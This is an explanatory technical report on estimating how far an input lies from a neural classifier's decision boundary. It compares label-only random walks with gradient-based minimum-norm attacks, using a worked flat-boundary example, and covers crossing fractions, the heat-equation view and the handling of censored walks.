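# Estimating the distance to a neural classifier's decision boundary: random walks compared with gradient-based minimum-norm attacks

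## What the distance to a decision boundary is

A classifier is a function, today usually a trained neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph one label from a fixed list. Most small changes to the input don't affect the label, but a large enough change, or a small one in the right direction, flips it. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label flips, and the distance from an input to that boundary is a common measure of how stable the input's label is.

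Researchers estimate this distance because they cannot compute it exactly for most networks in use. A random walk adds small random changes to the input, one after another, until the label flips. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, usually using the network's gradients. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same image, partly because they do not always measure the same quantity.

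### Scores, labels and the boundary

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers in all, each usually between 0 and 1. This list, x, is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The network computes a score for each class from x and predicts the class with the highest score.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) gives a definition that needs only labels, in which a point is on the boundary if inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close to it. For ordinary networks the two definitions nearly always give the same surface, and the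 second suits random walks because they don't use scores.

The boundary distance is then the answer to a minimisation problem, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write in this form:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

Here r is the change to the input and ‖r‖ is its length. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) points out that no closest input with a different label exists, because one can always find another slightly nearer the boundary. The boundary distance is the length that changes producing a different label can approach but never go below. The problem concerns the predicted label, not the correct one, so a misclassified image also has a boundary distance.

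### Measuring the length of a change

A norm is a rule for turning a change to many values into a single length. If a change darkens one pixel of a two-pixel image by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, its Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.5. Its maximum norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

The Euclidean and maximum norms of a change differ little for two pixels, but for an image with 3,072 values they can differ by a factor of √3,072, about 55. Spreading a change of Euclidean length 0.25 evenly over all the values alters each by about 0.0045, or roughly one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Concentrating it in one value shifts that value by a quarter of its range. Many published results use the maximum norm, so their distances are not comparable with Euclidean ones. From here on, distances are Euclidean unless otherwise stated.

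### The exact distance for a linear classifier

One kind of classifier allows an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes computes a single number, w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input value, and w·x means multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results. A positive total gives one label and a negative total the other. The boundary, where the total is zero, is a hyperplane: a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The distance from x to it is

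|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A change r reaches the boundary when it cancels the current total w·x + b, so w·r must equal −(w·x + b). A change of a given length moves the total most when it is parallel to w, in either direction, and it then moves the total by ‖w‖ times its length. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length |w·x + b|/‖w‖. That change is −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖², as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also states in a lemma.

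Suppose the two-pixel image has values 0.6 and 0.8, with weights 3 and 4 and b = −4. The weighted sum plus b is 1 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 0.2, and the shortest change darkens the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16. For the maximum norm, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute weights instead. The distance is then 1/7, or about 0.14, and the shortest change darkens both pixels by that amount. The choice of norm therefore affects both the distance and which boundary point is nearest.

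Dividing by ‖w‖ is essential because multiplying w and b by ten makes the score ten times larger without moving the boundary. A high score alone is therefore not evidence of a large distance. With more than two classes, the same formula applies to the difference in scores between the predicted class and each other class, and the smallest result is the distance to the boundary.

A flat boundary is also a convenient test case for estimation methods because the exact distance is known in advance. The invented example used throughout this report has an image of 3,072 values at distance 0.25 from a flat boundary, and a random walk whose Gaussian steps have standard deviation 0.01 per value. Its figures are calculated from the flat-boundary model, which assumes that the boundary near the input is a hyperplane. They were not measured on any network.

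### Why a deep network has no such formula

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If every unit stayed in its current state, on or off, the network would be linear and the formula would apply. But the states change with the input, so the boundary is made up of flat pieces, each belonging to a different pattern of states. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and the nearest piece may belong to a pattern very different from the one at x.

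Complexity theory suggests that no efficient algorithm can find this distance for every network and input. Deciding whether any label change lies within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network of n neurons when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. The corresponding task of proving that a ReLU network's output stays in a given range for every input in a region is co-NP-complete in the classification used in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026).

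These are statements about worst cases, and exact answers exist for some networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, 2017) expressed the problem as linear constraints with an on/off variable for each ReLU unit whose state could change. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they determined whether each test image had a label-changing input within a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. They found that 4.38% of the images did and proved that the rest did not. If a network's scores are polynomials, the method of Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, 2026) can find the nearest boundary point by solving a system of polynomial equations, although the upper limit on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

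### Upper bounds and lower bounds

The distance from the original input to any input that the classifier labels differently is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The straight line between the two inputs starts under one label and ends under another, so it must cross the boundary.

A lower bound is much harder to get because it requires a proof that no input within some radius has a different label. A failed search doesn't prove this, no matter how long it runs.

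Random walks and minimum-norm attacks both search for a change to the input that changes its label. The length of any such change is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so if a walk and an attack give different lengths for the same input, the smaller is always closer to the true distance. This rule does not apply to a walk's step count, which is not a length, or to a walk that stopped before the label changed, which gives no upper bound.

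How far an upper bound exceeds the true distance has to be measured. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared an attack's results with proved minima on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They started with the attack's result as the upper bound and zero as the lower bound, then used a verifier to test radii in between until the gap fell below 0.001. In the maximum norm, 38 of 90 runs finished. In those runs, the attack's changes had an average length of 0.042, compared with an average proved minimum of 0.038, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's best result. The gap can be much wider if the algorithm does not try to minimise length. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report an image for which an attack with a fixed distance budget of 0.5 returned a change of length 0.494, while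 their search found one of 0.178.

Certified lower bounds can also be loose, underestimating the distance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared them with upper bounds from an attack on ten digit images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound, with the true distance somewhere in between.

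Researchers have since tried verification tools on much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark set that includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters and inputs of 150,528 values. A tool may run out of time before it proves the property or finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues also note that the classification of an input extremely close to the boundary can depend on the details of a computer's arithmetic, so even a label change that has been found is slightly uncertain at that scale.

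Some published estimates apply the linear formula to a deep network's scores and slopes at x. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance, because the calculation doesn't find a point with a different label or prove that none lies closer. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared such estimates with the distance to the closest boundary point they could find. The estimates were about half that distance when it was less than 0.01, and sometimes a twentieth of it or less when it was larger.

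### Three quantities that share a name

Papers use "distance to the boundary" and "robustness" for at least three different quantities. Strictly, the boundary distance is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary point, which lies in the most damaging direction. In the worked example it is 0.25.

The distance to the boundary along a randomly chosen direction is a different quantity. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard showed in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that for a flat boundary in d dimensions, this distance is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the boundary distance. In the worked example, the median random-direction distance is about 20, roughly 80 times the boundary distance. Mickisch and colleagues describe the same pattern in trained networks, where the boundary is close in a "few" directions and farther away in most. The distance can also be measured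 along a direction fixed in advance, as in *Neural Expansion* (2026), a study of how networks generalise. Its formula divides the gap between two scores by the rate at which the gap closes along that direction, with a correction for curvature.

Another measure is the chance that noise of a given size changes the label. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimate it by adding random noise to an input many times (10,000 in their experiments on simple datasets) and counting how often the label changes. The result is a probability, not a length, and it depends on the noise as well as the classifier. For a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. In the worked example, a single draw of noise with standard deviation 0.01 per value would cross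 the boundary only in a 25-standard-deviation event, which effectively never happens. The chance rises to 0.6% at 0.1 per value and 16% at 0.25.

The boundary distance determines this probability for a flat boundary and a fixed level of such noise. For other boundaries, the probability also depends on their shape, which is Scher and Trügler's main objection to using the distance to the nearest input with a different label as a general measure of robustness. In an extreme case, if the flat boundary is replaced with a cube centred on the image, each face 0.25 away, the boundary distance is still 0.25. But noise of 0.1 per value now changes the label almost every time, because it can cross any of 6,144 faces instead of just one.

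### Uses, and the access each method needs

Researchers use boundary distances mainly to test robustness. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, proved that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, raised the minimum distance about 4.2-fold on the samples they examined. Researchers also study how the distances relate to generalisation, meaning a network's accuracy on new data, and use them in some privacy tests to guess whether an input was in the training data.

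The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the network. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each input value changes. Computing it normally requires the network's weights, and a tester with this gradient access can run either a gradient-based attack or a random walk. A random walk needs only label-only access, which means seeing just the predicted label, as with an online service that replies "cat" and gives no scores. For an image of 3,072 values, one gradient supplies 3,072 numbers that together indicate a promising direction, while one label shows only whether the input has crossed the boundary.

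## How a random walk estimates the distance

A single label gives little information about the distance, so the tester checks the labels of many points along random walks. Walks tend to take longer to reach the boundary when it is farther away. For a flat boundary, a short formula relates this time to the distance, so the tester can estimate the distance from how long the walks take.

### The algorithm

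The tester chooses a step size s, a step limit K and a number of walks N, and notes the label of the input x. The rest is a loop:

1. Set the current point y equal to x and the step count to zero.
2. Add to every value of y a separate random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Add one to the step count.
3. Check the label of y.
4. If the label differs from that of x, record y and the step count, and end the walk.
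5. If the label is the same and the step count has reached K, end the walk and record it as censored, meaning that its crossing time is some unknown number above K.
6. If the walk has not ended, return to step 2.
7. Start again from step 1 until there are N walks.

In *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*, Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) ran such walks on image classifiers. They used 10,000 walks of up to 400 steps from each image, which requires up to four million label checks per image. The walks are independent, so a computer can run them in large batches.

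### Choices the algorithm leaves open

The steps can be Gaussian, as above, or have a fixed length and a random direction. For images the choice hardly matters. A Gaussian step in the worked example has 3,072 independent components, and the sum of their squares varies little between steps, so nearly every step has a length within a few per cent of s√3,072, or 0.554. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, likewise note that in high dimensions most Gaussian samples lie close to the surface of a sphere. For a two-pixel image the lengths would vary widely, so the two kinds of step would behave differently.

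The number of steps needed to cross the boundary depends on what "step size" means. Here it is the standard deviation of the change to each value, which is 0.01 in the worked example. With fixed-length steps, it might instead mean the length of the whole step. A step of total length 0.01 is about 55 times shorter than one with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value, so the walk needs about 3,000 times as many steps to cross the same boundary.

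The random walk also requires a choice about how to handle pixel values that leave the range from 0 to 1. After k steps, each value has typically moved by s√k, which is 0.2 after 400 steps and 0.37 after 1,370. After 1,370 steps, a value that began at mid-grey (0.5) has about an 18% chance of lying outside the range, and a value that began at black (0) has a 50% chance. Gradient-based attacks rarely have this problem. *SparseFool* (2018) notes that most common algorithms ignore the pixel limits when they search for small Euclidean changes, because few values are likely to leave the range.

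The tester can let values leave the range, since a network will usually accept any numbers, but this isn't possible with an online service that takes only image files. The tester can instead clip, which replaces −0.03 with 0, or reflect, which replaces it with 0.03. If the steps are small and the tester clips after every step, clipping and reflecting give nearly the same walk, because a clipped value soon moves back inside the range.

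Clipping and reflection both affect the estimate. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that clipping makes the effective change shorter than the one the tester added. In a long walk, clipping also makes the image drift steadily towards grey, because black values can only become brighter and white ones only darker. The formulas below assume steps with no preferred direction, so they hold only approximately for a walk with clipping or reflection. The worked example ignores the pixel range.

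Some researchers let the walk continue after the label changes to explore the boundary rather than measure the distance to it. In *Structure of Classifier Boundaries*, Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026) did this with a Bayes classifier, a statistical model rather than a neural network, that assigns 101-letter DNA sequences to one of three viruses. Each step changes one letter. They ran 600 walks of 2,000 steps each, half starting at sequences known to lie on the boundary. Every walk crossed the boundary at least once, and they concluded that it is "never far away".

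The walks alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a 2,000-step walk changes each letter about 20 times on average and leaves little of the original sequence. Better evidence comes from the separate finding that 31% of the 5,869 sequences in the dataset were on the boundary, meaning that changing a single letter could change the label.

*Machine Learning of Implicit Combinatorial Rules in Mechanical Metamaterials* (2022) uses random walks to estimate the probability that a design for a structured material still has its original predicted class after a given number of steps. The predictions come from neural networks trained in the study. A walk that leaves the class and comes back counts as unchanged, whereas the algorithm above would have stopped it at the first change. For a flat boundary, stopping at the first change doubles the estimated probability of a class change.

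### Four quantities a tester can record

The simplest quantity to record is the crossing time, the number of steps before the label first changes. The path length is the total length of those steps, and the displacement at crossing is the straight-line distance from the input to the point where the label changed. The crossing fraction is the share of walks in a batch whose label changes within a given number of steps.

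Path length and displacement are easy to confuse, but they grow at different rates. For an input of n values, after k steps they are approximately

path length ≈ k · s√n

displacement ≈ s√(nk)

The path length is the number of steps times the length of each step. The displacement grows more slowly because the steps point in unrelated directions. In high dimensions, two random steps are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up, and k steps of equal length end √k times as far from the start as one step does. In the worked example, 400 steps give a path length of 222 but a displacement of 11.1.

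Neither figure is close to the boundary distance of 0.25. Even a single step, at 0.554, is more than twice that long.

The quantities also respond differently to the step size. If the tester halves s, the crossing time becomes about four times as large, because the walk needs that many more steps to get equally far from the input. The path length doubles, although the boundary hasn't moved, and the displacement at crossing stays about the same. Saying that an image is "1,370 steps from the boundary" is therefore meaningless without the step size, and the tester can make the path length as large as they like by taking smaller steps.

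### Only movement towards the boundary counts

We can convert these records to a distance by assuming that the boundary is flat. The shortest path from the input to the boundary then runs along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary brings the walk no closer to it.

In the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, the boundary was at distance 0.2, and the shortest change that reached it darkened the two pixels in the ratio 3 to 4. The unit vector pointing towards the boundary is therefore (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose one step brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.02. The step has length 0.022, but its progress towards the boundary is −0.6 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.01. The remaining distance is now 0.19.

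The same calculation works with 3,072 values. Let u be the unit vector towards the boundary. A step's progress towards the boundary is the sum of its random changes, each multiplied by the matching entry of u. The changes are independent and Gaussian with variance s², so the progress is Gaussian with variance s² times the sum of the squared entries of u, which is 1 because u has length 1. Each step therefore moves the walk towards or away from the boundary by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s, whatever the boundary's direction and however many pixels the image has.

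This reduces the problem to a walk on a line. A point starts at zero and moves by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s at each step, and the label changes when the point first passes d, the boundary distance. Georgiev and colleagues use the same reduction to argue that 10,000 walks are enough despite the high dimension, because the estimation problem is one-dimensional when the boundary is flat.

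After k steps the point's position is Gaussian with standard deviation s√k. The probability that it lies past the boundary at that moment is

Φ(−d/(s√k))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. After 400 steps of the worked example, s√k is 0.2 and the boundary is 1.25 standard deviations away. Φ(−1.25) is 0.106, so 10.6% of the walks would be past the boundary at step 400 if nothing had stopped them earlier.

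This is the same as the probability that adding noise in a single large step changes the label. Ford and colleagues use that version, with σ as the standard deviation of the noise per value and μ as the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier they obtain d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In their example, also with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time. The noisy images are about 5.54 from the original, but the formula gives a distance of about 0.23 to the nearest error.

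The single-noise formula can be useful even when the boundary isn't perfectly flat. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) derives it as the leading term for a smooth curved boundary when the noise is small. A smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales. A walk that has spread over a large region no longer meets the small-noise condition.

### Why checking every step doubles the chance

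A tester who checks only the last point of each walk misses the walks that crossed the boundary and came back. The reflection principle gives the number of walks missed. The University of Chicago lecture notes *Brownian Motion* attribute the principle to the French mathematician D. André.

Suppose the walks continue for all k steps instead of stopping at the boundary. After a walk first reaches the boundary, it is equally likely to move forward or backward at each step. Each possible continuation therefore has an equally likely mirror image, in which every move has the same size but the opposite direction. If one ends past the boundary, the other ends the same distance short of it.

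So of the walks that reach the boundary, half end past it and half end short of it. Since no walk can end past the boundary without having reached it, the number that reach it is twice the number that end past it. The crossing fraction after k steps is therefore

p = 2Φ(−d/(s√k))

In the worked example, about 1,060 of 10,000 walks of 400 steps would end past the boundary, and about another 1,060 would cross it and return. Checking every step detects both groups, so the crossing fraction is about 21%.

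The factor of two applies at every number of steps k. As k grows, the distance from the starting point to a flat boundary becomes negligible compared with the spread of the walks, so the share of walks that end past the boundary approaches 50%. The crossing fraction therefore approaches 100%, which means that every walk eventually crosses.

The argument assumes that a walk arrives exactly at the boundary. A real walk moves in jumps and usually lands slightly past it. It is therefore a little more likely than not to end on the far side, which makes the true factor slightly less than two. In the worked example, this overshoot lowers the crossing fraction at 400 steps by about one percentage point. The next section gives the correction, which the figures here do not include.

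### From the crossing fraction back to the distance

Solving the formula for d gives an estimate of the boundary distance:

d = −s√k · Φ⁻¹(p/2)

In the worked example, the tester sees 21.1% of walks cross the boundary within 400 steps. Half of that is 0.106, and Φ⁻¹(0.106) is −1.25. Multiplying 1.25 by s√k, which is 0.2, gives 0.25, the correct distance.

This calculation uses only the step size, the number of steps and the share of walks that crossed the boundary. It doesn't use the number of pixels or how far the walks end from the input, so walks that end 10 or 20 units away can still reveal a boundary only 0.25 units away.

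The formula for walks differs from Ford and colleagues' formula for a single dose of noise only in dividing p by two, but using the wrong one causes a large error. Putting the 21.1% of walks that cross the boundary into the single-dose formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.25. Putting the 10.6% of endpoints past the boundary into the formula for walks gives 0.32.

A tester can also fix the fraction and look for the number of steps that produces it. The median crossing time, at which half the walks have crossed, is convenient because Φ⁻¹(0.25) is about −0.674, so that

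d ≈ 0.674 · s · √(median crossing time)

This works only if at least half the walks cross before the step limit. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) uses a similar method but adds the noise all at once. It defines an input's persistence as the largest noise level up to which a chosen share of noisy copies keep their label, and finds this level by repeatedly halving a search interval. If the share is 90%, an image at distance 0.25 from a flat boundary has a persistence of about 0.195 per value.

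These estimates vary by chance because the crossing fraction comes from a limited number of walks. In the worked example, with 400 steps per walk, the standard error of the distance is about 0.002 (just under 1%) for 10,000 walks and 0.022 (9%) for 100 walks. The number of steps also matters because it affects how many walks cross. The formula gives an infinite distance if no walks cross and a distance of zero if they all do. For a fixed number of walks, the relative error is smallest when about 14% cross, and it is only slightly larger at 21%.

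Running more walks doesn't correct the error that arises when the boundary isn't flat. In that case, the formula returns the distance at which a flat boundary would have produced the same crossing fraction. This can be larger or smaller than the true distance, whereas the length of any change that flips the label is an upper bound on it.

### The worked example in full

The flat-boundary model gives the following results for an image of 3,072 values at distance 0.25 from the boundary, with a step size of 0.01 per value. The crossing time is the median, and the displacement and path length are for a walk that crosses at that time.

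| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Boundary distance | 0.25 |
| Crossing time | about 1,370 steps |
| Displacement at crossing | about 20.5 |
| Path length at crossing | about 760 |
| Crossing fraction after 400 steps | about 21% |
| Distance calculated from that fraction | 0.25 |

Setting p to one half gives the median crossing time. The boundary is then 0.674 standard deviations away, so s√k is 0.25/0.674, or 0.371, and k is about 1,370. A quarter of walks cross within about 470 steps, but another quarter need more than 6,100, and a tenth need more than 39,000. The average crossing time is infinite in this model, so the table gives the median.

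The displacement of 20.5 is a valid upper bound on the boundary distance, but it is 82 times the true distance. Almost all of the displacement is parallel to the boundary. The line from the input to the crossing point makes an angle of about 89.3 degrees with the shortest route. The sideways part grows with the number of pixels, for reasons covered in a later section.

Bisection would improve the estimate only slightly. The tester would check the midpoint of the line between the input and the crossing point, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the remaining segment is tiny. This gives a point almost exactly on the boundary, but still on the same line, which runs nearly parallel to the boundary. Bisection removes only the overshoot of the last step, which averages about 0.006 measured perpendicular to the boundary, so it shortens the displacement by about 2%, or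 roughly 0.5 out of 20.5.

Running many walks and keeping the shortest displacement helps more, but the estimate is still far too large. The first of 10,000 walks to cross the boundary typically does so after about 41 steps, at a displacement of about 3.6. This is 14 times the boundary distance, whereas the fraction of the same 10,000 walks that cross would give the distance to within about 1%.

### The continuous limit

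The formula for the crossing fraction becomes exact in the limit of ever smaller and more frequent steps. In this limit, the walk becomes Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movement over any period is Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the period. *Brownian Motion* explains that many properties of a random walk approach those of Brownian motion, including the farthest point reached. The crossing fraction depends on this farthest point, because a walk has crossed a flat boundary at distance d if its farthest progress towards the boundary exceeds d.

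Georgiev and colleagues convert steps into Brownian time with

t = ks²

The 400 steps of the worked example correspond to a time of t = 0.04, as do 100 steps of size 0.02 and 1,600 steps of size 0.005. All three walks have the same typical displacement, 11.1, and nearly the same crossing fraction, although their path lengths are about 222, 111 and 443 respectively. The crossing fraction is 2Φ(−d/√t), which depends only on the ratio of the distance d to √t.

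In their experiments, Georgiev and colleagues chose the step size s for each input. They picked a radius r around the image and set s = r/√(nk), so that a walk of k steps would have a typical displacement of r. The resulting crossing fraction describes the boundary within roughly that radius, so two images with the same crossing fraction can have quite different boundary distances if their radii differ.

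Exact formulas of this kind are rare. The mirror-image argument works because a flat boundary reduces the problem to one dimension. Georgiev and colleagues point out that the probability of reaching even a sphere centred on the starting point by a given time seems to have no closed formula, only an infinite series. For the boundary of a trained network, a tester has to estimate the probability by running random walks and counting how many reach the boundary in that time.

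### The heat picture

The crossing probability also has a physical interpretation, which gives *Heating Up Decision Boundaries* its title. If the space of images were a solid material with a starting temperature of 0, and a heater held the decision boundary at a temperature of 1 from time zero onwards, heat would spread from the boundary into the material. The temperature at the input x after time t would equal the probability that a Brownian path starting at x reaches the boundary by time t.

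The probability and the temperature are equal because they obey the same averaging rule and start from the same values. Over a very short time, a Brownian path moves from x to a random nearby point, so its chance of reaching the boundary from x is the average of its chances from those nearby points, with slightly less time remaining. Temperature follows the same rule because heat flow continually pulls the temperature at each point towards the average around it. At time zero, both quantities are 1 on the boundary, where a path has already reached it, and 0 everywhere else. The Feynman–Kac theorem makes this correspondence precise.

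Written as an equation, the temperature u obeys

∂u/∂t = ½Δu

where ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the temperature changes and Δu is the sum of its second derivatives in all directions, a measure of how far the temperature at a point is below the average around it. Georgiev and colleagues write the equation without the ½, which makes heat spread twice as fast as the Brownian motion they simulate. This doesn't affect their simulations. But anyone who solved their equation directly and put the resulting temperature into the flat-boundary formula would get a distance too small by a factor of √2, or 0.18 instead of 0.25 in the worked example.

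Solving the equation directly is impractical for images. The usual numerical method divides space into a grid, and even two points along each of 3,072 axes would make 2 to the power 3,072 points. Random walks avoid the grid because they estimate the temperature only at the input.

In the worked example, the input reaches a temperature of 0.21 after 400 steps and 0.5 after about 1,370. With a single flat boundary, the temperature depends only on distance and time. If there were a second flat boundary on the opposite side of the input, also 0.25 away, the distance to the nearest boundary would be the same, but heat would reach the input from both sides and its temperature after 400 steps would be 0.42. The single-boundary formula would then give a distance of 0.16 instead of 0.25. The crossing fraction therefore depends on how much boundary surrounds the input as well as how close the boundary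 is, and Georgiev and colleagues use it mainly to study the boundary's shape.

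## How step limits and stopping rules change the estimate

In the worked example, half the walks cross the boundary within about 1,370 steps, but a tenth need more than 39,000. Few testers will wait for the slowest walks, so an experiment needs rules for when to stop, and handling them carelessly can change the estimated distance several-fold.

### Three stopping rules

Ending a walk when the label first changes does not distort the estimate, because the factor of two in the crossing-fraction formula accounts for this stopping rule. Continuing the walk would only use more label checks.

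A step limit of K is harmless if the tester treats the crossing time of each censored walk (one stopped at K before it crosses the boundary) as an unknown number above K. Replacing those unknown times with K, or leaving the censored walks out, causes errors in the estimate.

A tester can also end a batch early, for example when the first walk crosses or when the budget for label checks runs out. If the decision to stop depends on the results so far, the usual formulas can fail. Suppose a tester runs 400-step walks one at a time, stops at the first that crosses, and reports one divided by the number of walks as the crossing fraction. In the worked example the true fraction is 21%, but the reported fraction averages 42%, because a chance early crossing ends the experiment and gives a high estimate. To remove this bias, the tester can continue until r walks have crossed, where r is at least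 2, and report (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of walks.

### Why the average crossing time depends on the limit

With a flat boundary and no pixel limits, every walk eventually crosses, but the expected crossing time is infinite. The average crossing time is therefore an unreliable summary of a batch of walks.

The slowest walks are responsible. After a large number of steps k, the share of walks that have not yet crossed is approximately

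0.8 · d/(s√k)

In the worked example, the chance that a walk hasn't crossed the boundary after k steps is 20/√k, so 2% of walks are still going after a million steps. Halving that share takes four times as many steps. The expected crossing time is the sum of these chances over all k, which is infinite because terms proportional to 1/√k add up without limit. *Stochastic Resetting and Large Deviations* (2024) derives the same result for a diffusing particle, which has an infinite mean time to reach its target even though it arrives with probability one.

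Without a step limit, running more walks makes the average crossing time larger instead of steadier. To reach a flat boundary N times as far away, a walk has to cover the distance d N times in succession, so its crossing time is the sum of N crossing times for the distance d. Crossing times grow with the square of the distance, so this sum is typically N² times a single crossing time, and the average of N walks is typically N times a single crossing time. In the worked example, the average of 100 walks has a median of about 137,000 steps, and the average of 10,000 walks has a median of about 13.7 million.

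With a step limit, the average is finite, but its value depends mostly on the limit. The table gives the expected averages for the worked example.

| Step limit | Walks that cross | Average with censored walks counted at the limit | Average with censored walks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21% | 366 | 239 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 3,400 | 1,780 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 39,000 | 19,700 |

Recording the step limit as a censored walk's crossing time makes that time too short. Dropping censored walks is worse when the limit is low, because only the walks that happened to reach the boundary early remain. At a limit of 400 steps, the tester would average only the fastest fifth of the walks.

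A tester who mistook the averages in the third column for median crossing times and put them into the median formula from the previous section would get estimates of 0.13, 0.39 and 1.34 for the same image. The true distance is 0.25.

Both averages also obscure differences between images, since neither can exceed the limit. If the boundary were twice as far away, at 0.5, a limit of 400 would give averages of 399 and 323 instead of 366 and 239. The crossing fraction would show the difference much more clearly, falling from 21% to 1.2%. The average that counts censored walks at the limit is useful only for budgeting, because it is the expected number of label checks per walk.

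### Estimates that allow for censored walks

The crossing-fraction formula, d = −s√K · Φ⁻¹(p/2), needs no correction for censored walks because it uses only p, the share of walks that crossed by step K, and censored walks simply count as not having crossed.

The median crossing time is also safe if more than half the walks cross, because the censored walks all belong to the slower half and their exact times don't matter. At a limit of 400 steps the worked example has no observable median. But the tester can use any share q that is smaller than the crossing fraction, and find the step k by which that share of walks had crossed:

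d = −s√k · Φ⁻¹(q/2)

For example, 10% of walks cross within about 231 steps. Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, and 1.645 × 0.01 × √231 is 0.25.

These methods use a single point on the curve of crossings against time. A likelihood uses all the recorded times. It measures how probable the observed results would be for each possible distance d, and the estimate is the distance that makes them most probable. Under the flat-boundary model, a walk that crosses at step k contributes the probability density

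d/(s√(2πk³)) · exp(−d²/(2s²k))

and a censored walk contributes the probability of not crossing by step K, which is 1 − 2Φ(−d/(s√K)). Multiplying the contributions of all the walks and taking the logarithm gives

log L(d) = Σ [ln d − d²/(2s²kᵢ)] + c · ln(1 − 2Φ(−d/(s√K))) + constant

where the sum runs over the walks that crossed, kᵢ are their crossing times and c is the number of censored walks. A computer can find the maximum by trying values of d.

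If no walks are censored, the maximum has a simple formula:

d = s · √(N / Σ(1/kᵢ))

The quantity under the root is the harmonic mean of the crossing times, which is the number of walks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their crossing times. It converges even when the ordinary mean doesn't, because a very long walk adds almost nothing to the sum of reciprocals. In the worked example, the harmonic mean is 625 steps, so the estimated distance is 0.01 × √625 = 0.25.

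A low step limit therefore also reduces precision very little. For 10,000 walks in the worked example, the likelihood estimate has a standard error of 0.73% at a limit of 400 steps, compared with 0.71% if every walk ran until it crossed. Using the crossing fraction alone gives a standard error of 0.89%. Nearly all the information about the distance comes from the early crossings.

A Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool in medical statistics, is useful when walks were cut off at different steps, for instance because a computer stopped in the middle of a batch. If xⱼ walks cross at step j, out of rⱼ still running just before it, the estimated share that has not crossed after step k is the product of

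1 − xⱼ/rⱼ

over all steps j up to k. Take five walks with a limit of 400. One crosses at step 100, an interruption ends another at step 200, a third crosses at step 300, and the last two reach the limit. The estimated share still uncrossed is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, so the crossing fraction is 47%. Counting the interrupted walk as a failure to cross would give 40%, and dropping it would give 50%.

The curve assumes that whether a walk was interrupted is unrelated to how close it was to crossing, but it doesn't assume a flat boundary. If every walk has the same step limit, the curve equals the ordinary share of walks that haven't crossed.

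### When no walk crosses

If none of N walks crosses the boundary, the crossing-fraction formula gives an infinite distance, but the tester can still put an upper limit on the crossing probability p. The chance that N independent walks all fail to cross is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, so p is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence.

Under the flat-boundary model, this excludes any distance shorter than

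−s√K · Φ⁻¹(1.5/N)

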